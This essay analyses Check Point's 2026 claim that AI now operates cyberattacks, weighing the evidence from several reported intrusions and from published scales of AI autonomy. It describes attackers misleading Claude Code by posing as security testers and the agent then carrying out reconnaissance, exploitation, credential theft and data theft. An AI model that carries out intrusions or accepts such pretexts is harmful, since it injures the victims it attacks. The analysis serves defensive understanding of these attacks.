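# The evidence behind Check Point's July 2026 claim that AI now operates cyberattacks

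## What the report claims and what it rests on

In July 2026, Check Point Research published its *AI Security Report 2026*, the second in an annual series. The report's main claim is that AI has moved from helping attackers prepare cyberattacks to running them. Check Point Research is the intelligence arm of Check Point Software Technologies, a computer-security company based in Tel Aviv, and studies malicious software and the groups behind it. The company sells products that block attacks on networks, email and cloud services, and counts more than 100,000 organisations as customers.

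The report has seven chapters and runs to 56 pages, according to a Straits Times story that Hiru News reprinted. Nine pages cover attackers' use of AI. The rest covers attacks on AI systems, forged voices and faces, the company data that employees paste into chatbots, Check Point's own products, and advice for heads of security. The case that AI operates attacks takes up about two of the nine pages, under the heading "AI as a live attack operator".

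Check Point Research argues in the report's chapter on products that security teams working at human speed cannot keep up, and that defence now requires an AI-powered prevention engine, which Check Point sells. The company therefore gains from wording its claim strongly. The wording may still be right, but the incentive is a good reason to ask who observed the attacks and what they saw.

### Intrusions, operators and agents

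An intrusion is a break-in to a computer network, and security researchers divide it into stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker finds out which machines and software the target runs. Initial access is the first foothold, often gained through a stolen password or a flaw in a program that faces the internet. Exploitation is the use of such a flaw to make a machine do something its owner never intended. Credential theft is the collection of passwords and digital keys, which allow lateral movement from the first machine to others on the same network. The attacker then steals data and uses it, for example to extort the victim, sell it or choose the next target. Real attacks skip stages and return to earlier ones. Researchers call everything after the first foothold post-compromise activity.

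In security usage, the operator is whoever does the hands-on work inside the victim's network, such as typing commands, reading the output and deciding what to try next. The term excludes the programmer who wrote the tools and the boss who picked the target. Check Point applies the word to AI, so "human operator" here means the person who directs the AI.

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. An attacker who asks a chatbot for a command still has to copy the command, run it and read the result. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run a command, read the output and go on to the next command without waiting for a person. Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic makes for programmers, is an agent, and it appears in at least three of the five live attacks that Check Point Research lists. One typed instruction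 to an agent can set off many commands, so the claim that AI operates the attacks depends on how much a person decided between those commands.

### How Check Point words the claim

Lotem Finkelstein, a vice president at Check Point Research, writes in the report's introduction that AI ran exploitation autonomously, issuing thousands of commands over dozens of sessions "with minimal human direction", and that criminal groups breached government agencies "using AI as the primary operator rather than a background assistant". Both phrases allow for some human involvement, since minimal direction is still some direction and a primary operator implies a secondary one, presumably a person.

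In Check Point's press release *AI Has Crossed from Assistant to Operator* (2026), dated 13 July, Finkelstein describes AI as "running operations as a sole operation", of a kind that once required a skilled team. This is the strongest wording of the claim and the hardest to interpret. Taken literally, it means that no people are involved in the attack. It may mean only that one attacker with an AI now does what used to take several people. The release's main example supports the milder reading, since it is a breach in which "a single operator", who was human, "ran two commercial AI tools together". A day later, Check Point Research posted an online summary of the report with almost equally strong wording, saying that AI "now runs the operation".

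The weakest wording of the claim also comes from inside the company. A top Check Point executive, who is not named, told Nextgov/FCW, a news site on US government technology, that the shift does not yet amount to fully autonomous hacking. Defense One also ran the story, as *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack*. The reporter describes AI as becoming "an extra set of hands" and writes of less human direction than researchers had previously seen. That could be true even if a person still made most of the decisions. The quoted phrase also describes something rather close to an assistant, the role AI has supposedly left behind.

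The executive's remark is consistent with the introduction, because AI can do most of the work in an attack that is still some way from fully autonomous. But it contradicts "a sole operation" taken literally. The claim to test is therefore the middle one, that AI is the main operator and works with little human direction. Check Point narrows even this claim in places. The press release describes minimal direction "between steps", and in the chapter on products Check Point Research describes AI handling the work "between check-ins", which implies that a person still checks in.

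The wordings also differ in how much of an attack they cover. Check Point Research writes in the report that AI plays a role in "nearly every stage". The press release has "every stage", and the web page that offers the report for download, Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026), has "every major stage". Even translating a phishing email would count as playing a role. The report's examples are social engineering (tricking people into granting access), malware development, live intrusion support, tool building and research into software flaws. Only live intrusion support takes place inside a victim's network, and the word "support" again describes AI as an assistant.

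### From "force multiplier" to operator

Finkelstein opens the 2026 report by recalling that a year earlier Check Point described AI as a "force multiplier" that made existing techniques faster, cheaper and more accessible. The company's 2025 publications made that case in somewhat different words. The first edition, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025), says that attackers use AI to enhance their capabilities and that AI-developed malware is still "in the early stages". The accompanying summary, Check Point Research's *Exploring the State of AI in Cyber Security* (2025), likewise says that criminals use AI to streamline their work, and adds that it lets even low-skilled attackers scale up quickly.

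In the first edition, Check Point Research relayed a Google analysis that had found state-linked groups from more than 20 countries using Google's Gemini model at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to the automation of data theft. The use of AI throughout an attack was therefore already known by 2026, but AI doing the operator's job at those stages would be new.

Check Point also used the older framing more recently than "a year ago" suggests. In January 2026, Check Point Research's *Cyber Security Report 2026* (2026) still carried the heading "AI as a Force Multiplier Across Cyber Attacks". Two months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that ran largely through Claude Code. On 29 March, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reported only "early signs" of AI as a real-time part of attacks. That part of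 the digest mentions no victims, and its main evidence is RAPTOR, a legitimate open-source tool that turns Claude Code into a security-testing agent, along with forum posts in which criminals showed interest in it.

Check Point's language had changed eight weeks later. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), dated 26 May, has a section headed "AI as Live Attack Operator". The section rests on two cases that had become public in April: a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, and Bissa Scanner, a campaign that scanned millions of websites and stole passwords and keys from the ones it broke into. Check Point presented the Mexican breach as stronger evidence than Anthropic's espionage case because it came with records from the attacker's own servers. Independent researchers had disputed Anthropic's account because the company published no indicators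 of compromise, the technical traces (addresses, file fingerprints) that let others check for an attack.

The conclusion of the May digest is milder than its heading. The researchers write that AI now operates as "an attack component, not just as a development aid", which is a weaker claim than saying that AI operates the attack. They even call Claude Code an "interactive exploitation assistant" when describing the Mexican breach. In a blog post about the digest, Check Point described AI's role in the same breach as "the operational core of the attack", and by July the breach had become the leading example of AI as more than an assistant. The description became stronger between May and July, but the counts of sessions and commands stayed the same.

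The attacks also began before Check Point changed its wording. The Mexican intruder was active from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, and Bissa Scanner had been running since September 2025. Other people published two detailed investigations between the March and May digests. Their publication was a good reason for Check Point to revise its view, but it is not evidence that attackers changed their behavior that spring.

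### The argument in four premises

With the competing phrases set aside, the argument comes to this:

1. In some intrusions, AI did the hands-on work on the victim's systems.
2. People gave it little direction between one step and the next.
3. AI's part covered nearly every stage of the attack.
4. The practice has spread from states to ordinary criminals.

From these Check Point concludes that AI has crossed from assistant to operator.

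The premises need different kinds of evidence. A single well-documented case is enough to show that AI has done hands-on work in at least one attack. Showing that people gave little direction is harder, because an investigator needs to see their instructions as well as the commands that were run. A person who types one instruction that sets off fifty commands may have made the only decision that mattered, or may have left nearly all the decisions to the AI. If people were steering closely, the AI was a force multiplier rather than the operator of the attack.

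The references to attack stages are ambiguous. They could describe one attack in which AI worked from reconnaissance through to data theft, or several attacks in which AI did separate tasks, such as writing malware in one and sorting stolen files in another. Only the first supports calling AI an operator. Check Point's blog post refers to "routine criminal deployment", but one state-linked campaign followed by one criminal case would show only that criminals can use AI this way, not that they often do.

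### Who saw the attacks

Check Point Research lists five live attacks, each of which someone else investigated first-hand. Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, which it tracks as GTG-1002, after seeing the activity on its own service. Gambit, a security company, documented the Mexican breach. Check Point credits Gambit by name in the blog post, as does TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'*, but the July press release attributes the details to "industry reports". In another case, The DFIR Report found the attacker's server open to the internet and described it in *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026).

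The fourth case is a database theft that took less than an hour. The original account is *AI agent at the wheel* (2026) by Sysdig, a cloud-security company, which describes the theft as the first intrusion driven by an AI agent that its research team has captured. The last case is a campaign against FortiGate firewalls, devices that guard the edge of a company's network. Its original source is slightly less clear, because Check Point Research links to a post on the blog Cyber and Ramen, whereas Rescana's *AI-Assisted Attack Compromises 600 Fortinet FortiGate Firewalls Worldwide in Five-Week Campaign* (2026), a security vendor's summary, points to Amazon.

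Check Point's own researchers exposed VoidLink, a large piece of attack software that one developer built with an AI coding tool, and analysed the internal messages of the Gentlemen, a ransomware group.

| Case | Who first documented it | Did Check Point see it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Anthropic, November 2025 | No, cites Anthropic |
| Mexican government breach | Gambit, April 2026 | No, cites Gambit |
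| Bissa Scanner | The DFIR Report, April 2026 | No, cites The DFIR Report |
| One-hour database theft | Sysdig, May 2026 | No, cites Sysdig |
| FortiGate campaign | Amazon, according to Rescana; also Cyber and Ramen, February 2026 | No, cites Cyber and Ramen |
| VoidLink | Check Point Research, January 2026 | Yes, the software and the developer's working files |
| The Gentlemen | Check Point Research, 2026 | Yes, the group's messages |

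Check Point directly observed people building software and choosing among AI models, but its accounts of AI inside a victim's network come from others. In the Bissa Scanner case, Check Point Research places AI "one step back from exploitation", so at most four cases could support the claim that AI now operates cyberattacks.

The introduction obscures this. Finkelstein writes "We documented intrusions" in which AI issued thousands of commands across dozens of sessions, which matches the Mexican breach's 5,317 commands and 34 sessions. The line "We watched criminal groups breach government agencies at scale" fits only that breach, though the report elsewhere attributes it to a single person. Hiru News went further, saying that the report draws on threat intelligence from Check Point's customer base, where the company analyses around 200 million blocked attacks a day. The report does include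 measurements from Check Point's products, but they concern other matters, such as malicious instructions aimed at AI systems and employees' use of chatbots, and none of the five live attacks came from that data.

Second-hand evidence can still be good, since investigators who have an attacker's own server are better placed than a firewall vendor to say what the AI did. But Anthropic's disclosure and Check Point's retelling of it count as one observation, as do Gambit's investigation and the digest, blog post, press release and report that Check Point based on it.

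Check Point has many customers but no live case of its own, and its May digest offers a plausible reason. Check Point Research explains there that the commands an AI issues look much like those of a skilled person, so the victim's defences do not reveal which one is attacking. Every operation in that digest came to light through an attacker's carelessness or an AI provider's monitoring. The July report changes "every" to "most", which fits the appearance of the Sysdig case, where a security company caught the agent at work.

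## How the report separates AI-run from AI-assisted attacks

Check Point Research never defines "operator" or gives a rule for scoring a case, either in the chapter on AI-powered attacks or in the other six chapters. In the closing advice for heads of security, Check Point's Fred Streefland tells them to "perceive AI as a live attacker", but not how to tell such an attacker from a person with a chatbot. The report has a graded scale of autonomy for forged identities, but not for intrusions. The scale sorts fake text, audio and video by whether a criminal prepares them in advance, generates them live or leaves the whole conversation to AI. Check Point can therefore name the one combination that nobody has yet seen, which is fully autonomous interactive video.

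The report also uses the word "operator" inconsistently. The heading "AI as a live attack operator" applies it to AI, but the text below calls the person behind Bissa Scanner "the operator" and the AI tools that person's "working environment". In the chapter on identity, "a single operator" is a human criminal who runs several AI voice calls at once.

### The test that the cases imply

The case descriptions imply three criteria for separating AI-run from AI-assisted attacks. The first is whether AI executes commands on live systems. Check Point Research sets Bissa Scanner apart because AI stayed "one step back from exploitation". The second is how often a person steps in. The report uses the phrases "minimal human direction" and "between check-ins", and says the most dangerous attackers get AI to chain stages together "without needing to step in themselves". The third is whether AI or a person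 chooses the next step. The report cites the one-hour database theft as an indication that AI "now makes real-time operational decisions".

In an AI-run operation, an AI system issues commands on the victim's systems and chooses many of the next steps, while a person sets the goals and checks in. In an AI-assisted operation, people carry out the attack and use AI for advice, code, translation or analysis. A third category, the AI-built tool, is attack software that someone wrote with AI but that runs without it.

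Check Point describes AI's role differently in each case. It gives the percentage of tactical work done by AI for the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the number of instructions and commands for the Mexican breach, and the duration of the database theft. For the FortiGate campaign, it says only that attackers used AI "at multiple stages". These measures cannot be compared with one another, and the duration is weak evidence of AI's role because an ordinary script can also empty a database quickly.

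### Bissa Scanner, the boundary case

Bissa Scanner is the only live case that Check Point classes as AI-assisted rather than AI-run, so it is the best guide to how the report separates the two. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* names Zach Stanford of Microsoft and Renzon Cruz of Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, as the analysts who examined the attacker's exposed server. The server held more than 13,000 files, including transcripts of the attacker's sessions with Claude Code.

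A conventional program broke into the systems. According to The DFIR Report, the scanner fetched lists of targets, tried to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in software that many websites run, and collected passwords and keys wherever the attempt succeeded. It scored each success and sent the attacker a one-line alert on the messaging app Telegram with the victim's identity, the level of access and the secrets within reach. It also uploaded the stolen files to online storage in batches. The analysts counted more than 900 confirmed break-ins, and the storage held over 30,000 distinct file names from twelve days in April 2026. The scanner needed no human input between victims, and the analysts describe no language model in this part of the attack either.

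The attacker used Claude Code on the scanner rather than on the victims. It helped the attacker read the program's code, understand how the scanner assigned jobs, find out why it missed some targets, review performance tests and document the project well enough to rebuild part of it. Some of the output shows Claude planning improvements. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, ran on the same server using a Claude model and had control of a browser. The DFIR Report concludes that both tools were part of the environment the attacker used to operate, repair and extend the system. It describes no command that either tool issued on a victim's machine.

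"One step back from exploitation" is therefore a fair summary of the published evidence, but some doubt remains. The analysts also write that the tools were "supporting exploitation activity and workflow orchestration", and orchestration could mean more than repairing code. OpenClaw can take actions as well as give advice. The published account shows how the attacker had set it up but includes little about what it then did.

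The evidence that AI ranked victims is thinner, which matters because ranking is the closest AI comes in this case to making an operator's decision. Check Point Research lists "prioritizing high-value access" among the tasks the AI tools were used for. The DFIR analysts attribute that task to the human operator, who sorted the access, checked the stolen data and concentrated on financial, cryptocurrency and retail companies. They say an AI-enabled workflow made the sorting more efficient, but they do not show a model choosing a victim. In its May digest, Check Point Research also attributes the Telegram alerts used for sorting to OpenClaw. The DFIR Report found what appear to be two separate Telegram bots, and the alerts came from the one in the scanner's own scripts.

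The digest is also inconsistent about the Bissa Scanner case as a whole. Its summary lists "mass exploitation platforms" among the cases of commercial models "executing autonomous attack workflows", and Bissa Scanner is the only such platform it describes. A few paragraphs later it gives AI a less direct role, and its conclusion again uses Bissa to illustrate AI as "an attack component". Based on what the analysts published, Bissa Scanner was an AI-assisted operation.

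The AI was one step back from exploitation, so it did not execute the attack itself, but it may still have mattered a lot to the attack's success. If Claude found why the scanner was missing targets, the fix would have affected every later scan in a campaign that scanned millions of sites.

### Malware that consults a model

LAMEHUG, also known as PROMPTSTEAL, is malware that gets commands from a language model while running on the victim's computer. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported it in July 2025 and linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state-backed group. PolySwarm's *Rise of the AI Enabled Malware* describes it as a program disguised as image-generation software. The program prompts Qwen, a Chinese model available through the AI company Hugging Face, for commands that collect details of the machine and its network and copy the user's documents.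 It runs these commands "blindly" and sends the results to the attackers' servers.

LAMEHUG meets two parts of the implied test, because it runs a model's commands on a live system and no person intervenes between them. But PolySwarm reports that the results go to the attackers and does not mention their going back to the model, so the model apparently cannot use them to choose its next step. The program requests a fixed set of tasks, and the model writes the commands for them. According to *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a classification of AI threats by the security company Sophos, these commands differ from one machine to another. That variation helps attackers by making the malware harder to recognise, but it falls well short of running an intrusion.

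*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, defines an agent partly as a system that evaluates the outcome of each action it takes. LAMEHUG takes actions but does not evaluate their outcomes.

PromptLock has a similar design. Its model writes scripts that search a computer's files and copy them out, and the program became known as the first AI-powered ransomware. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* says it was a proof of concept for an academic paper, so it shows what is technically possible but not what attackers have done. Check Point Research writes that malware of this kind has been "seen in the wild", then calls both programs "more proof-of-concept than something used at scale". That description slightly understates the use of LAMEHUG, which attackers deployed against Ukrainian government targets, and overstates the use of PromptLock.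 The report discusses both under malware development rather than live operation, which makes sense only if the test for an AI-run attack includes whether the AI chooses the next step.

### A phishing service with models inside

EvilTokens is a criminal service that rents out phishing attacks. Its fake login pages capture access to a victim's Microsoft account, and language models then do much of the skilled work. Check Point Research's May digest describes the steps. A small model from Meta's openly available Llama family reads up to 5,000 stolen emails in batches of 250 and extracts account numbers, payment deadlines and who reports to whom. A larger Llama model drafts a fraudulent payment request in the victim's writing style and assigns a score. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translates stolen emails for criminals who do not read English, and an ordinary mailing program sends the payment request.

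EvilTokens is AI-assisted fraud, though the assistance is very extensive, and Check Point files it under criminal tooling rather than live operators. The models do much of the work, on real stolen data, for customers who need to know nothing about AI. But the people who built the service fixed the order of the steps and chose which model handles each. Nothing in the digest suggests that a model can abandon one mailbox for a more promising one or look for another way into the company. The score is the closest thing to a decision, and the digest does not explain how it is used. The translation feature implies that customers read the stolen mail, so they presumably make some choices themselves.

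### A worm with no AI

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The Morris worm of 1988 infected thousands of computers within a day, without further instructions from the student who released it. In the report's chapter on attacks against AI systems, Check Point Research describes a modern worm, Shai-Hulud, which stole login credentials as it spread through hundreds of widely used code packages and tens of thousands of code repositories in November 2025. The description does not mention an AI model guiding the spread.

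"Minimal human direction" supports Check Point's claim only if there is also evidence that AI was making the choices. A worm gets no human direction after its release, which is less than in the Mexican breach or any other case where a person checks in. The Morris worm spread this way in 1988 without AI, so the absence of human direction is not enough to make a program the operator of an attack.

### Automation, autonomy and AI involvement

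The examples differ in automation, autonomy and AI involvement, which are easily confused. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) takes the first two concepts from robotics. Automation means carrying out predefined tasks without a person, as when a factory robot repeats the same weld thousands of times. Autonomy means that the system perceives its surroundings, reasons about what it does not know and adapts its actions to reach a goal in situations its designers never programmed it for. AI involvement is separate from both, since a model can contribute to an attack weeks before the attack starts.

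| Example | Is a language model involved? | Does it run without a person between steps? | Does AI choose the next step from the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading worm | No | Yes | No, it follows written rules |
| Bissa's scanner | Only in repairing and improving it | Yes | No, it follows written rules |
| Claude Code in the Bissa campaign | Yes | No, the attacker worked with it | It planned changes to code, not moves against victims |
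| LAMEHUG | Yes, while it runs | Yes | No, it supplies commands for set jobs |
| EvilTokens | Yes, while it runs | Yes, for reading and drafting | No, the order of steps is fixed |

The distinction between automation and autonomy is not perfectly sharp. A worm that tries a second password after the first one fails has, in a sense, chosen its next step, but only from a list that a programmer wrote. An agent can compose a step that nobody listed. A large number of commands is therefore poor evidence of autonomy, since even a scanner issues millions. Better evidence would be that the AI met something unexpected, dropped its plan and tried another approach without being told to.

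### What the published scales measure

Several researchers and companies have tried to grade autonomy, but they use labels such as "Level 3" to mean different things. On Mayoral-Vilches's scale, which runs from 0 to 5 and borrows from the levels of driving automation, a Level 3 system carries out complete attack sequences in well-defined scenarios but needs a person when something unusual happens. Recorded Future uses Level 3 for attackers who have built a model into their attack chain, and it places LAMEHUG at that level. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) puts 39 of 47 offensive systems at Level 3 and reports that the offensive systems largely work without human approval. These are research systems that often run in closed test environments, so the high proportion is weak evidence about criminal attacks.

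The top level of a scale is usually the clearest, but it is the least useful here because Check Point's main claim stops short of full autonomy. The dispute is about the middle levels, which are broad. Mayoral-Vilches reserves Level 5 for systems that need no human at all, and argues that a system doesn't qualify if a person can veto any of its actions. He cites XBOW, a security-testing product that was advertised as fully autonomous although the company's own staff reviewed its findings before submitting them. Recorded Future likewise reserves its highest level for campaigns with no human oversight. It had verified no such campaigns, and it placed GTG-1002 one level lower, as a contested case.

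Some of the scales also measure things other than the AI's independence. Recorded Future puts PromptLock at Level 1, two levels below LAMEHUG, because it was an experiment, although its model does at least as much. That is reasonable for a company asking how seriously attackers use AI, but it does not measure how far the AI acts alone. Mayoral-Vilches designed his levels for security testers, and in his table Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the AI can fix weaknesses as well as exploit them. Attackers have no reason to want that ability.

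Sophos comes closest to the distinction Check Point needs. In an AI-generated attack, a person runs the operation and AI supplies an item such as code or a phishing email. In an AI-augmented attack, the person and the AI share responsibility. In an AI-orchestrated attack, the AI runs the operation toward a goal the person sets. Sophos classifies LAMEHUG as AI-augmented and GTG-1002 as AI-orchestrated. It puts the Mexican breach in two groups because parts of it fit different descriptions. A single label for a whole campaign can hide this mixture, so it makes more sense to classify each task separately.

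Two papers on AI use "operator" in opposite senses. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names its five levels after the user's role: operator at the lowest level of AI autonomy, then collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), the operator is the AI, which is a junior operator at the third level of capability and a senior operator at the fourth. Check Point also uses the word for the AI, but a reader who knew only the 2025 scale would take "operator" to mean the role a person gives up when AI takes over.

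Both of those works separate what an agent can do from how much independence people give it, a distinction that matters for Check Point's evidence. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without humans, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. That finding is already dated. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, completed all thirty-two steps of a simulated network intrusion. The test shows how much an attacker could now hand over to a model, but not how much was handed over by the attackers in Check Point's cases, some of whom acted months earlier and used other models.

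A single number may be the wrong way to measure autonomy. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose control of AI systems, lists at least five dimensions of autonomy: the length of the task, the range of possible actions, the openness of the environment, the authority that people delegate and the ability to create further agents. One of its scenario classes covers multi-step work with periodic human checkpoints, which is roughly what "between check-ins" describes. A higher class covers agents that change live systems under standing authority. An agent inside a victim's network could fit both.

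### Three measures for a clearer definition

Most of the confusion about AI's role in cyberattacks would clear up if reports separately stated how much of the work AI did, how much humans directed it, and who made the decisions. An attack can score high on one of these measures and low on another, as EvilTokens and the worm show.

AI's share of the work depends heavily on how the work is measured, so a percentage is meaningful only if the investigator states the measure. Suppose an agent runs 950 commands to map a network, and a person types the 50 that open the main database. AI ran 95 percent of the commands, but its share of the hours could be far lower, and the theft depended entirely on what the person did. Ordinary software should also be counted separately. In the Bissa campaign, the scanner performed nearly all the break-ins, so dividing the work only between human and AI would credit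 one of them with the scanner's work.

A measure of human direction has to consider what people told the AI as well as how often they instructed it. "Continue" and an order to log in to a particular server with a particular account are each one instruction, but the second leaves the AI very little to decide. Approvals also count as human direction. Mayoral-Vilches treats even a later review as human involvement, which seems right if the reviewer could have stopped the action but less convincing if the data had already been stolen.

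Decisions are the hardest to measure, but they matter most in judging whether AI was the "operator". An investigator would look for points where several next steps were open and ask who chose. Choosing which organisation to attack, whether to go deeper and when to stop matters more than choosing the exact form of a command. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that in earlier AI-enabled attacks a person "still set the objective and drove the operation forward". Only the second is the operator's job, so AI can still count as the operator when a human sets the objective, but not when a human drives the operation forward.

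An operation is AI-run when AI does much of the hands-on work inside the victim's network, receives sparse, general instructions, and makes many of the choices about what to do next. "Much" and "many" have no natural cut-off, so two careful analysts could classify the same case differently. They could at least see where they disagreed if they assessed the three measures separately.

Investigators also need fuller records to judge a decision than to count instructions, because they must know what the AI had just seen, what instructions it had and what it did next. Mayoral-Vilches asks companies that sell autonomous testing tools to publish complete logs, including the agent's reasoning, and complains that they release edited walkthroughs instead. For a criminal intrusion, investigators get such logs only through an attacker's mistake or from an AI provider.

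## How much of the work AI did: the GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Check Point's report gives a percentage for AI's share of the work in only one case, the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Check Point Research writes that Claude Code "reportedly handled 80–90% of the tactical work" across roughly 30 target organisations. The figure comes from Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

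Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts involved, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The targets, which Anthropic has not named, were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The attackers had built a program that assigned tasks to many copies of Claude Code and combined the results. It also let Claude run security-testing tools that anyone can download, such as network scanners and password crackers.

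### What Claude did and what people decided

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, people chose the targets and entered them into the framework. They also misled Claude by claiming to be security professionals testing defences. Anthropic describes Claude's part in this phase as minimal.

Claude then did the reconnaissance on several targets at once, with almost no guidance. It catalogued their systems, studied how users logged in and looked for weaknesses. At one organisation that the attackers got into, it also mapped the internal network and identified valuable systems such as databases. A person decided whether to go further. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Claude reported its findings and did not start testing for ways in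 until a human had reviewed them.

Anthropic gives an example of the third phase, the search for exploitable flaws. Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, wrote and tested code to exploit it, and produced a report. After a person approved, Claude used the code to get in and started exploring. Claude's work took one to four hours, and the person's took two to ten minutes. Claude apparently tried the code on the target before anyone approved its use, so the approval came slightly later than the phrase "authorizing exploitation" suggests.

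In the fourth phase, Claude collected passwords and digital keys, worked out which systems each one opened, and used them to move through the network. Anthropic is inconsistent about the human role in this phase. In its overview, it says people authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement. In its detailed account, it says they only reviewed the credentials and approved access to "particularly sensitive systems", which would let Claude enter most systems without asking.

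Anthropic reported that Claude acted most independently in the fifth phase, data theft. In its example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, extracted account details, created a hidden account for later access, sorted the data by intelligence value and wrote a summary. This took two to six hours, and a person then spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to take. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic analysis, adds that a person directed the final download to the attackers' machine.

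The sixth phase, documentation, ran alongside the others. Claude kept records of the systems, credentials and data it had found, so the attackers could stop and resume without reconstructing their progress. Anthropic found signs that the attackers later handed their access to other teams. Its account does not cover what those teams did or whether they used AI.

### What the percentage counts

Anthropic has described the figure in at least four ways. These descriptions appear in the full report, in its blog post of the same title, and twice in testimony to Congress by Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) is the transcript of that hearing, held on 17 December 2025.

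| Where the figure appears | What AI did 80–90% of |
|---|---|
| Full report | "all tactical work" |
| Blog post | "the campaign" |
| Graham's spoken testimony | Work that previously required humans |
| Graham's written testimony | The campaign's "tasks" |

These are different quantities, because the campaign includes the choice of targets and tactical work does not. Graham's written version is the clearest because it also describes the other 10 to 20 percent as tasks in which people directed Claude and reviewed its output. But Anthropic has not published a list of tasks or explained what counts as one.

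Anthropic's figure for the human share of the work is higher than its other numbers imply, whether the work is measured in requests or hours. According to the blog post, people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points per campaign, while Claude made thousands of requests at the peak. Six human decisions would be well under 1 percent of those requests. In the two worked examples, people account for roughly 3 to 5 percent of the combined time if the short human times are paired with the short AI times and the long with the long. Anthropic may have counted larger units of work, or people may have done a good deal besides the critical decisions. The full report describes the human share as an estimate based on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, which supports little more precision than "mostly AI".

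No one outside Anthropic has published an independent count of how much of the work AI did. Anthropic had the best view of the campaign because it could see both what the attackers typed to Claude and what Claude did. But it acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude. Its total would therefore omit anything the attackers did by hand or with other software, which would make AI's share look larger than it was.

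The 80 to 90 percent figure almost certainly leaves out the large amount of human work that went into building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and was "human intensive". Once the framework existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button. Leaving out this preparation is reasonable when asking who ran the attack, but less reasonable when presenting the figure as AI's share of "the campaign".

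The framework also makes it harder to separate human work from AI work, because it was ordinary software that did some of the work. Anthropic writes in one passage that Claude broke complex attacks into smaller tasks. In another, it writes that Claude carried out specific technical actions while the framework's "orchestration logic" kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. If the framework's code determined what came next, some of the apparent autonomy came from rules that a person wrote, and Anthropic does not separate that part from what Claude decided.

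Anthropic argues that the speed of the operation "proves" that the attackers used an autonomous model. A day after publication, it corrected the rate in its blog post from thousands of requests per second to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". Even the lower rate rules out a person typing each command, but it doesn't show that AI chose the commands.

### A share of tasks and a share of judgement

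People made most of the large decisions, however much of the work Claude did. They chose the target organisations, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised at least some uses of stolen credentials and decided what data to take. The framework gave each copy of Claude a narrow task without the context of the whole attack, so it could decide how to test a server but had little basis for judging whether the campaign was worth continuing.

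Claude's own decisions were smaller, but they went well beyond following a script. Guru and colleagues write that Claude chose what to probe next without waiting for the operator. It also adapted when it found unexpected infrastructure, such as a system for signing software packages. This is the best evidence from the campaign for calling AI the operator, but it would be stronger if Anthropic had published the relevant part of a session.

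It is unclear how much the human approvals mattered. The operators reviewed Claude's recommendations as well as its findings, so in some cases Claude may have made the decision and a person merely agreed. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the human inputs included "yes, continue". An operator who always typed that was steering very little. But CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram at which a person checked the output or sent Claude back for more work. Anthropic has not released figures on how often the operators refused or redirected Claude, which would help show how much the approvals mattered.

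Outside experts also disagreed about AI's role. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, calls the operation "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. She doubts the 90 percent figure and thinks existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considers the attacks themselves trivial but thinks critics are missing what was new, that AI largely drove the coordination. Both can be right, since AI can coordinate the work between decisions that people make.

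Anthropic's staff describe the campaign more cautiously in interviews than the company does in its report. The blog post calls it a large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", but Klein told CyberScoop that "you still need a human operator" and that this was why Anthropic had not called the attack fully automatic. He estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. Graham similarly told Congress that one human had managed the work of a ten-person team. The House Committee on Homeland Security's announcement requesting that testimony, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), uses a milder description still, referring to an "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" operation.

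If Anthropic's account is accurate, the operation was AI-run rather than just AI-assisted, because Claude issued commands on victims' systems and chose many of the next steps while people set the goals and checked in. Like the manager in Graham's comparison, those people still decided where Claude went and what it was allowed to do there. Check Point's phrase "minimal human direction" therefore describes how often people intervened much better than how much their interventions mattered.

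### Few successes and some invented results

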